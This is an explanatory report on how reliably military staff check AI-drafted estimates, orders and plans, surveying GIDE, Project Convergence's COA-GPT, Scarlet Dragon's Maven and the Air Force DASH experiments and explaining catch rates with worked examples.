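# How well people check AI-drafted military staff work: the evidence from exercises and trials

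## What is military staff work, and what does checking a machine draft involve?

Military staff work is the preparation of estimates, plans, orders and briefings on a commander's behalf. The commander decides what a unit will do. Staff officers gather the facts, work out the options, and put the decision into a form that other units can act on. In the last few years, armed forces have begun to use large language models for part of this writing. These are AI systems trained on text that write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. Thousands of people use the US Army's CamoGPT every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army began prototyping it in 2024, and the Pentagon has since opened a larger platform, GenAI.mil, to more than three million people.

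These models make mistakes, and the usual answer is that a person will check what they write. In *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, Stenson quotes Creed, the Army's doctrine director, as promising that humans will review every line for accuracy. Creed was talking about field manuals, but officers who use AI for orders and plans make much the same promise. This promise doesn't specify how the person should check each line, which matters a good deal.

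### What a staff produces

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) is a handbook for the staffs of battalions (several hundred soldiers), brigades (several thousand) and divisions (ten thousand or more). Staff officers divide the work by subject, with separate sections for areas such as intelligence, operations and supply. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its field. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a paper by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, lists the contents of a running estimate as facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks.

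A fuel example from the Army's handbook shows how an estimate works. A brigade has 200,000 gallons on hand, enough to manoeuvre for another 24 hours. The staff should therefore ask for 400,000 gallons more and set a limit on the advance in case the fuel does not arrive. If the 24-hour figure is wrong, the recommendation is probably wrong too. Villanueva and colleagues want staffs to brief the conclusion without the arithmetic, but to keep the arithmetic ready for someone else to verify.

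A course of action is a worked-out option for carrying out the mission. It consists of a sketch on a map and a written statement of who does what and why. The Army requires it to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete, and distinguishable from the other options.

The operations order is the formal document that tells subordinate units what to do. It has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supply, personnel and medical support), and command and signal. Annexes on subjects such as intelligence, fires and engineering follow these paragraphs and can be far longer than the order itself. The mission paragraph must state who, what, when, where and why. In one of the handbook's examples, 1st Brigade secures a named route by 0400 on 22 August so that humanitarian supplies can move along it.

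US Army staffs produce these documents through the military decision-making process, which has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff collects the relevant documents, updates its running estimates and sends subordinate units a warning order, a short early notice of what is coming.
2. Mission analysis. The staff extracts the tasks that the higher order states or implies, identifies constraints and assumptions, and proposes a mission statement.
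3. Course of action development. The staff works out one or more options.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games each option against what the enemy might do.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the options against criteria that the commander has approved.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks an option, changes one, or rejects them all.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen option into an operations order, which the commander approves before it goes out.

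The staff is short of time at every stage. As a rule, a headquarters spends no more than a third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If the operation starts in 48 hours, that gives the staff 16 hours. On the handbook's generic timeline, 4 hours 48 minutes of this go to mission analysis and 3 hours 12 minutes to producing the order, including any final check.

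Staff also build later documents from earlier ones. The statement of the chosen course of action becomes the core of the order, and the running estimates become the starting point for the annexes. A wrong figure from mission analysis can therefore appear consistently in several parts of the finished order.

Staffs checked their own work for mistakes long before AI. In what the U.S. Army calls reconciliation, they review the whole order to make sure its parts are complete and agree with each other. In a crosswalk, they compare the order with those of higher and adjacent headquarters to find disagreements.

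### What language models draft, and how the drafts go wrong

Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe how their brigade staff used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order. For the brigade's own order, the lead planner talked through the operation at the map for twenty minutes while software transcribed the talk. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft in the correct format. AI tools also drafted warning orders, timelines and the tables that coordinate the timing of units' actions. The officers developed courses of action themselves, by hand.

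The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action and could cut planning from hours or days to seconds. A set of instructions on DVIDS, the US military's media service, tells Anthropic's model Claude to act as the staff of an army corps in a fictional war in 2030. Claude must prompt the user for the unit, the operation's name and any existing order or estimate before it produces anything.

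All of this output is a machine draft until a person, the reviewer, has checked it. A model's errors are hard for the reviewer to spot because they do not look like errors. Language models sometimes fabricate information, which DefenseScoop mentions among the objections to using them to write doctrine. The three captains use the term "hidden confidence" for text that is polished, correct in style and false. An order has a very regular form, which a model can reproduce almost perfectly whether or not the content is right. Gaps and clumsy phrases often show that a tired officer has written a weak paragraph, but a machine draft has few such signs.

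Current models can divide 60 by 20, so a wrong travel time is less likely to come from bad arithmetic than from taking a distance from the wrong annex or keeping an old figure after somebody changed the route.

### Reading, comparing and recomputing

A reviewer can check a draft in at least three ways. Reading for sense means judging whether the draft, on its own, is clear and coherent. Comparing means checking whether its names, places, tasks and times match those in the source document. Recomputing means working out the result again from the inputs.

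Suppose a division orders a battalion to reach an assembly area 60 km away by 0600, moving at 20 km/h. The machine draft of the brigade's order has the battalion leave at 0345, cover the 60 km at 20 km/h in 2 hours 15 minutes, and arrive at 0600.

The error appears only when someone divides the distance by the speed, 60 by 20, and gets 3 hours instead of the draft's 2 hours 15 minutes. The battalion has to leave at 0300 to arrive by 0600. If it leaves at 0345, as the draft says, it arrives at 0645. Reading the draft for sense doesn't reveal the error, because the sentence is clear and 0345 plus 2 hours 15 minutes is 0600. Comparing the draft with the division's order doesn't reveal it either, because the distance, speed and deadline all match and the order gives no travel time.

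The captains at Fort Polk report travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, so the 45-minute error in this example is realistic. The draft's figure of 2 hours 15 minutes would be exactly right for a 45 km route, so it could have been left over from an earlier route.

An attentive reader might notice that 60 km at 20 km/h should take longer, but that reader has calculated the travel time, which is recomputing. Reconciliation and the crosswalk might miss the error. If the timeline and the movement annex repeat the 0345 departure, the order is consistent with itself and meets the division's deadline on paper.

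A reviewer who recomputes a figure must also know what it is supposed to measure. Three hours is the time the first vehicle takes to arrive. Fifty vehicles at ten to the kilometre form a column 5 km long, which needs another 15 minutes to close up at 20 km/h. If the division wants the whole battalion in place by 0600, even a 0300 start is too late.

A reviewer should notice some errors just by reading the draft, such as the same company being both the reserve and the leading force in the attack. Other errors, such as a plausible boundary line that does not exist in the division's order, can be found only by comparing the draft with that order. Comparing and recomputing are slow, and an order with its annexes can contain hundreds of names and figures, so in practice the reviewer has to choose what to check. "A human reviewed it" can therefore describe anything from a quick read to several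 hours of rework.

None of these checks shows whether a plan is good. The Army's handbook describes comparing courses of action by adding up scores, and warns that this method can treat one gallon of fuel as equal to one casualty. A reviewer could find every sum correct and still have a ranking no commander should use. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, argues more broadly that staffs should not rely too heavily on a system's numbers, because morale, leadership and the enemy's reactions are hard to calculate. Often there is no answer key for a course of action, and in those cases whoever judges it can only give an opinion on whether it is wrong.

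### Measuring the review

When there is an answer key, researchers can count how often reviewers are right or wrong. The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that reviewers find. Wrong acceptance is keeping or adopting incorrect machine output, and wrong rejection is discarding correct machine output.

Suppose a draft contains 100 checkable items, 80 right and 20 wrong. The reviewers strike out 14 of the wrong items and, by mistake, 4 of the right ones.

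| | Kept | Struck out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right items | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong items | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The rate of wrong acceptance is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the rate of wrong rejection is 4 out of 80, or 5%. About 93% of the items that survive review are right, even though the reviewers missed nearly a third of the errors, because the first figure is a share of all accepted items and the second is a share of the errors alone.

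Judging reviewers requires both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct items they wrongly reject. A reviewer could get a perfect score on the first by striking out everything, which would make the machine useless, or on the second by keeping everything, including the errors. When an officer has to accept or reject a machine's recommendation as a whole, there is no list of errors to find, so the natural measures are how often officers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

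The accuracy of the drafts is a separate measurement from the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a draft contains E errors and reviewers catch a share c of them, the issued order contains E × (1 − c) errors, assuming the reviewers add none. A staff whose model makes 2 errors and whose reviewers catch neither issues an order with 2 errors, and so does a staff whose model makes 20 and whose reviewers catch 18. An inspector who saw only the finished orders would rate the two staffs equally. But if a less familiar mission caused the first staff's model to make 20 errors and its reviewers still caught none, all 20 would go out.

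An officer told Breaking Defense (2026) that a brigade using AI in training could send out a warning order in under half an hour, which left more time for war-gaming. That speed helps the battalions waiting for the order, but it does not show how many errors the order contained or how many a reviewer had removed. A staff could use the time saved to check the draft more carefully, but it could also use it for something else.

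Published accounts tend not to separate these measurements. The captains' article reports that three brigade orders took roughly 23 hours each, that the tool made fewer errors than people do when they pull tasks out of a long order by hand, and that the section chiefs caught the errors. The article gives a measurement only for speed; the other two claims are judgements. Calculating a catch rate would also require a deliberate method of finding out how many errors nobody noticed.

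### Exercises, experiments and trials

Whether anyone looks for those errors depends partly on why the event took place. The armed forces use the words "exercise" and "trial" loosely, so it helps to sort events by what the organisers want to find out.

Exercises train people and test whether a unit can do its job. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, Harrell (2026) reports that, in the Army's large command exercises, observers saw that division planners often went straight from developing a course of action to choosing targets, without first war-gaming it. Exercises are good at producing this kind of finding about staffs. The rotation at Fort Polk was also an exercise. The brigade used AI tools while training there, and what its officers learned about errors was a by-product.

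An experiment is meant to answer a question about a tool or a method. Ideally the organisers decide in advance what they will measure, give comparable groups the same problem with and without the tool, and score the results by a fixed standard. The Army has included COA-GPT in its largest experiment. An event of that size can be called an experiment and still have no group working without the tool, in which case it cannot show what difference the tool made.

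A service trial puts a tool into ordinary work to find out whether people use it, what they use it for, and whether it runs on the service's networks. CamoGPT's early years fit this description. A typical result of a trial is the number of daily users, which is useful for deciding whether to keep paying for the tool but doesn't show how many of the figures those users checked.

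## What have the large joint and Army exercises reported about review?

Large headquarters have used AI tools in three American exercise series: the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon runs for all the services; the Army's Project Convergence; and Scarlet Dragon, which belongs to a single Army corps. None appears to have published figures on how many errors reviewers caught and missed. The organisers mostly wanted to know other things, such as whether data reached the right people and how fast a headquarters could act on it. Still, one test in 2024 came fairly close to measuring review.

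### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The series, GIDE for short, began in 2020 at U.S. Northern Command, the headquarters that defends the American homeland. Its director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, explains the reasoning behind it in *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ordinary exercises take place every 12 to 18 months, so a staff may wait more than a year to try out what it learned in one. GIDE was to run every 90 days, with software engineers sitting next to the officers who used their tools. The aim was to connect the data of the separate services and commands so that commanders could decide faster and with better information.

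MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over the series and relaunched it in January 2023 with the fifth round. (The Pentagon has since renamed the office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).) The 2023 rounds ended with what Strohmeyer calls a delivery event, which succeeded if users said the software helped them with their daily work. That test is sensible for software that people might otherwise refuse to use, but it is a weak test of accuracy because a tool can also seem helpful when nobody notices its errors.

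In a more ambitious test at GIDE 9, in March 2024, officers from several combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations around the world, had to plan a movement of supplies. They had very little time to produce the recommendation that a command's logistics chief would normally make on how to move them. One team had a generative AI tool and the other worked in the usual way. The tool displayed its sources so that users could check for made-up information.

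Strohmeyer called this a single-blind test. According to Breaking Defense, the assessors did not know which team had produced which plan. This matters because an assessor who expects the AI to do well, or badly, might otherwise mark its plans accordingly. The blinding may not have worked perfectly, since machine prose can be easy to recognise. But a test with two teams, the same kind of problem and blinded assessors is much better than asking users whether they liked the software.

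When the interviewer asked for the results, Strohmeyer gave no scores. He said the technology was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses, and that it was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. One such use was searching public sources for changes in an area's road network. Another was preparing information for commanders, which takes staffs hundreds of hours. A model could write the first draft, and a person would then edit it.

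This second example is the source of the rule quoted in Breaking Defense that AI output is "initial content creation, not the final answer". Strohmeyer was talking about commands' daily briefings in general, so the remark does not describe what the officers in the logistics test did with their drafts. Task Force Lima, the Pentagon group then writing guidance on generative AI, had a related rule. Its head, Captain Xavier Lugo, said that "a human is always accountable" and that an officer could not blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report. This rule establishes who is responsible for an error, but an officer can be accountable for a figure without having looked at it.

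Breaking Defense reported at the time that Strohmeyer's team was still working through the feedback. No scores from the test appear to be public, and Strohmeyer's account leaves out how many officers took part, how the organisers chose the teams and what the assessors were scoring. Even with a full set of scores, nobody could have told good drafting by the tool from good checking by the team unless the organisers had kept the tool's first answer as well as the plan the team handed in.

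The display of sources is the most concrete aid to review reported from GIDE 9, and it helps with some errors much more than others. It makes comparing a draft with its sources quicker, but an officer who wants to be sure of a travel time still has to recompute it. If a bridge on the route collapsed that morning and the tool's data do not yet include the collapse, no source will show it. The display also helps only when officers use it, and Strohmeyer did not report how often those in GIDE 9 did.

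Wilcox and Pfaff report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (2025) that Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant that GIDE paid for, tended to estimate movement times from its data instead of calculating them. Newer models are better at these calculations. Perhaps more worryingly, the people who found the fault had no way to get it fixed, because GIDE's funding covered licences but not further development. Donovan did not improve, although Strohmeyer had presented quick repair as the main attraction of the GIDE series in 2024.

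The organisers published less about the AI in later rounds, although those rounds used more of it. GIDE 13 took place in April 2025 alongside Project Convergence. According to an internal document described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025), the exercise added generative AI tools from several companies to existing work on manoeuvre, intelligence, fires and logistics, and greatly sped up the handling of complex information. A defence official did not answer the outlet's questions about who had made the tools or what the staffs had used them for, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were drafts to check.

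GIDE 14 was to join Pacific Sentry, an annual U.S. Indo-Pacific Command exercise in which headquarters staffs face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported beforehand that the command would use AI decision aids there for the first time. A spin-off called GIDE X runs smaller events on data integration problems, according to MeriTalk. There appear to be no public scores from any of these events for how well people reviewed drafts.

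Other parts of the American military may not have learned much from the series either. *Defense Command and Control*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the Pentagon devise a framework to measure the progress of its joint command-and-control projects and a way to share lessons from them. This suggests that commands could not already look up what others had found.

One joint command, U.S. Space Command, has described a review step outside the series. At a command summit, four teams used AI tools to evaluate the command's processes, and staff members then verified the output, which one participant called "AI generated, human curated". The teams switched to a different tool on the second day, which is a good way to compare tools and styles of prompting. To learn how well staff verified the output, the organisers would have had to give the same flawed draft to several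 people and see what each of them found.

### Project Convergence and COA-GPT

Project Convergence is a series of large Army experiments that also involve the other services and allies. The latest, Capstone 6, took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, with about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, its central purpose was to validate Next Generation Command and Control. This system replaces the Army's separate programs for fires, supply and airspace with shared data and a set of applications.

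The soldiers tried more than 90 technologies there, and the Army Research Laboratory brought COA-GPT, its experimental planning tool. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe how an early version worked in *COA-GPT*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, but the procedure is still a useful example of how a person can revise a machine's plan.

The user supplies the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and map coordinates. The system adds standing instructions and short excerpts from doctrine, for instance on the envelopment and the frontal attack. The instructions require the model to give every friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit.

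Within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, a short description and a list of commands. The description has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the other options. Those are four of the Army's five tests for a course of action, so the model is assessing its own plans, and a reviewer still needs to check its claims.

The software then draws the plan on a map, with blue arrows for movement and red arrows for attacks. The officer picks a plan, types a comment in ordinary language, and receives a new version, repeating this as often as necessary. The system simulates the plan and reports how it performed only after the officer approves it, so the officer has to judge the plan from the map and the summary. The officer also needs to recheck each new version, because the model may have changed something that nobody asked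 it to change. That did not happen in the one plan that Goecks and Waytowich illustrate, where the aviation units still had the task from the first comment after the second comment.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, defeat 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods. With human comments, the scores rose and varied less, and the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the game live.

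To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two comments, word for word, on every plan. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to have the scout hold one bridge and to split the remaining ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. Nobody needed to read the draft to write these comments, so they were not really review. The rise in scores shows that the model could follow instructions and that these instructions suited this map. The experiment did not test whether an officer would have spotted the weakness in a particular plan.

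The sample is also smaller than it looks. Each version of the system played 50 games, but these were five plans run ten times each. The game is mostly deterministic, so nearly all the variation came from differences among the plans.

A simulation gives the reviewer of a course of action something to check it against, which is rare, but someone has to decide how to score the results. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, even after humans commented on the plans. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because each unit kept its opening command for the whole game, while the human expert and the older AI methods could adjust during the game. The scoring partly hides these losses. Leaving aside the points for bridges, a plan that destroys nine enemy units and loses six earns 30 points, the same as one that destroys five and loses two, though many commanders would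 not consider them equally good.

By Capstone 6, the laboratory and another Army directorate had been developing COA-GPT for more than four years, and soldiers had tested it regularly. According to the U.S. Army, the version used there let leaders draw on a shared map to show the AI what they wanted. This should prevent some errors, because a line on a map is harder to misread than a sentence about it, but somebody still has to check the draft that the AI produces. The laboratory's next questions include how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need most. Its article was published on 24 July, while the exercise was still running, and describes aims but no results. No later count of the plans that officers accepted, changed or rejected appears to be public.

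The Army judged the command system as a whole in Capstone 6. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve says that the Army was testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale", and the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, calls the system "functional but not optimized". The Army said it was ready to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps headquarters later in 2026.

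DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) is an independent and less flattering account, based on a reporter's four days at the exercise and conversations with dozens of soldiers. The soldiers liked the live tracking of units and some of the AI applications. They also reported that hardware overheated, that connections dropped fairly often, and that some applications did not show all the data they needed. Missing data is a particular problem for reviewers, who cannot check a draft against a report that is not on the screen.

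Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) lists inaccurate AI outputs alongside cyberattacks and data delays as faults that could kill people in combat. The Army's cybersecurity teams scan the new software continuously, before and after soldiers start to use it. These scans find security holes in the code but would not catch an error in a drafted plan, such as a battalion's departure time set 45 minutes too late.

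### Scarlet Dragon

Scarlet Dragon has produced the most quoted number from the three exercise series. The XVIII Airborne Corps, which commands several divisions and deploys at short notice, started it in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. It has since grown into an event held three times a year, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

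The corps wanted to speed up targeting. Its staff had to find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those it could not lawfully attack, rank the rest, and assign each to a unit that could fire on it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps used the exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, which highlights possible targets in images for an analyst to examine, then passes each request along the chain of people who must approve it. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the work and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

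A cell of roughly 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in American history. In the first round of exercises, passing a target from the satellite image to the unit that fired took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

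These figures measure manpower and tempo. Neither would change if more of the targets were wrong, unless the corps left wrong targets out when it counted performance, and Probasco does not describe how the corps determined that its performance matched 2003. In the first round, an algorithm found the target, an inflatable tank, in a satellite image, and a Marine missile system struck it. An inflatable tank is a good stand-in for testing speed, but in a war it would probably be a decoy that the reviewer should reject.

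The comparison with 2003 is also limited because it sets a series of exercises against a real invasion. Much of the reduction in staff came from changes that have little to do with judgement. Maven gave the fires staff direct access to satellite images that they had struggled to get before, and it replaced a chain of manual steps for requesting permission and matching weapons to targets. Such changes can greatly reduce the number of people needed without making anyone better or worse at spotting a machine's mistakes.

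Checking a target also differs from checking an order. An analyst decides whether a highlighted shape is a tank. The details of an operations order depend on each other, so an officer cannot judge them one at a time. Someone who is good at checking targets might be no better than average at checking orders.

The figures do give a rough idea of how much time people would have for review. Army leaders hope that Maven will let them make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 people made all of these, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If two people looked at every target, each would have 36 seconds. The rate is a goal, and the corps might spread the work over more people. But some of the 2,000 people in the older cell must have noticed errors while doing other work on the same target, and a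 cell of 20 would have far fewer chances to do so.

Probasco does record one case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it. This is encouraging because it shows that people who work with a tool every day can notice when its performance declines. But the soldiers noticed a general decline, and Probasco does not report how many individual targets the algorithm had missed or mislabelled by then.

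Scarlet Dragon's organisers could have counted errors, because they know where they set out the practice targets. A course of action usually has no such answer key. But the exercise has never been run to produce that kind of count. During the December 2025 round, which tested drones, air defences and the passing of target data to rocket launchers, a warrant officer praised it because "it's not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". Participants bring an idea and see whether it works. This freedom encourages invention but probably makes a careful count of errors less likely.

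The series may move closer to staff work. In 2024 the corps' deputy commander said its specialists were exploring whether the same approach could show commanders their supply chains and let them test how supply would affect an operation. Officers would then have to check estimates, which can be wrong in the same ways as a fuel estimate.

### Allied forces in the American series

Allies have taken part in several of these events. NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, which Probasco credits partly to Maven's ability to restrict what each user can see. These restrictions solve a security problem but may make review harder. An allied officer who is allowed to read a draft but not the classified report behind it would get little use from a display of sources, and could judge only whether the draft makes sense.

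The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* shows soldiers of Battlegroup ANZAC training with a small drone at Capstone 6, which is unrelated to checking drafts. The U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments are more relevant. British and Canadian operators took part in them, according to the Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the machines produced plans far faster than people did, but people still had to check that the plans were viable.

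The XVIII Airborne Corps planned to take Scarlet Dragon to Japan in 2026, for the annual Yama Sakura exercise with the Japanese army. Yama Sakura is a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staffs practise planning and directing a campaign. If the staffs use AI for this work, they will have AI-drafted estimates and orders to check, possibly in two languages.

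## How many machine-made plans were sound in the Air Force's experiments, and who judged them?

The large joint and Army exercises produced figures for speed and manpower, but none for the quality of the machine drafts. The US Air Force has published such a figure. In September 2025, in the third experiment of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that military operators made themselves. The Air Force has published much less about who judged the plans, and apparently nothing about how often operators noticed the bad ones.

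### How the sprints worked

Each DASH lasted two weeks and took place in an unclassified building in Las Vegas, which made it easier for companies and allies to take part. The operators were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Teams of programmers from several companies, and one from the Air Force, each built a tool for one part of the operators' job and revised it as the operators gave feedback. The organisers then compared how people did with and without the tools.

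The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, or ABMS team, which works to connect Air Force and Space Force operations, led the series. Its model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes three of the 13 as a sequence. The operator decides what to do about something on the battlefield, such as a hostile ship, then picks the best weapon for it, and then works out the whole action, including support such as refuelling. DASH-1, DASH-2 and DASH-3 each covered one of these decisions, in that order.

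The Air Force calls the options in these experiments courses of action, but they are much smaller than the Army's. An Army course of action covers a unit's whole mission, while one from DASH typically addresses a single problem, such as how to strike one target, and sets out the aircraft, weapons, routes and support. Small plans are easier to grade, which may be why the Air Force has a percentage and the Army does not. Because the DASH plans are so small, the 97% can't be assumed to apply to an operations order with its annexes.

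### DASH-1: seven times faster

In April 2025, American and Canadian operators worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the operators had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

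Having a baseline is a strength in a two-week event, but the operators did the run without tools first. By the second run they had practised and had discussed their work with the programmers, which may explain some of the speed-up. The second set of scenarios may also have been easier or harder. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tools, but that would have been awkward because the programmers were still writing them.

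Cannon's phrase "on par" could mean that the software had the same error rate as the operators or that it made the same number of errors. Suppose the operators alone gave 40 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the software gave three times as many valid answers. At the same error rate, the software gave 120 answers, 30 of them wrong, which leaves someone with 20 more wrong answers to find. With the same number of errors, it gave 90 valid answers and 10 wrong ones, and was much more accurate than the operators. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* took the result to be more decisions with no loss of quality, which fits either reading. The Air Force called its findings an initial analysis and gave no error figures for the software or the operators.

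Cannon credited the speed-up to the operators and software working together, but the error comparison covered only the software's answers. It therefore doesn't show whether the operators removed the software's errors or passed them on.

### DASH-2: "on par", but not always viable

Six companies and an Air Force team took part in DASH-2, in July 2025, with tools that matched weapons to targets. When a tasking appeared in the operators' system, the tool returned a ranked list of forces that could carry it out, often with its reasoning. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, told reporters that the operators needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

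That makes the software 120 times faster per batch, or 400 times faster per option, the figure Breaking Defense calculated. Others at the event gave smaller numbers. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, by then the ABMS team's director, put the speed-up at 16 times, and an airman recalled that the job took about ten minutes without AI. They were presumably timing different things, but it is hard to be sure without a published method.

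The statements about accuracy differ more. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) rated the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Around the same time, Claude told reporters that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He described the errors as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target in cloudy weather, which can stop the sensor from working.

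Software that matches the operators' error rate may still be wrong quite often, and the Air Force did not publish that rate. The only percentage from DASH-2 concerns one company's tool. About 70% of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Nobody has reported a rerun that confirmed this projection.

The recommendation in Claude's infrared example names a real target and a real weapon, and it reads well. To find the fault, a reviewer has to remember what kind of sensor the weapon uses and check the weather over the target. An experienced battle manager could probably do this easily for a familiar Air Force weapon, but DASH-2 also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make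 full use of other services' systems. He valued this kind of tool because it could suggest options he would not have thought of, but his lack of training would also make it hard for him to notice when a suggestion was wrong.

Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. So operators were looking at the output critically and noticing some errors, but nobody has reported what share they caught.

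### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

British operators joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH-3, and the tools now had to build whole courses of action. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were stranger, such as an unexplained electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy vessel adrift and in need of protection. The U.S. Air Force reported that the tools could produce options in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and "tactically valid". The operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same description.

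Ohlund qualified this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour. Most of the participants knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put the operators under stress to make the conditions realistic.

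The operators were also unfamiliar with the data. They normally work on classified networks with real performance figures, but in Las Vegas they had unclassified approximations. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets that listed missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the 97% tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages so that its software could use them.

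These caveats explain the low human score more than they discredit the high machine score. Operators with familiar problems and their own data would probably do much better than 48%. The machine score of 97% came after people had carefully prepared the inputs. In a war, reports arrive late and in several formats, and some are wrong, so a crew should probably expect a lower score. But AI models have improved a good deal since September 2025, and newer ones may need less preparation.

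The 97% is also the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48% appears to describe the operators as a group, so the comparison probably favors the machines. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew.

DASH-3 may also have left out one known source of error. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, describes weather as something for the crew to discuss and work around. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the tools ever had to account for cloud over a target. If they did not, they could not have repeated the infrared mistake from DASH-2.

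Ohlund added that his team saw no hallucinations. The Air Force's article defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, the 3% of the best tool's options that failed seem to count. Ohlund presumably meant invented facts, but a plan can fail without containing any, as the plan involving the infrared weapon did.

A commander needs only one good plan for each problem. Suppose a crew offers three options, each with a 48% chance of being viable. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The real figure would be lower because one crew's options would tend to share mistakes, but a 48% viability rate doesn't mean that the operators failed at half the problems. They would still have to work out which of their own plans to discard.

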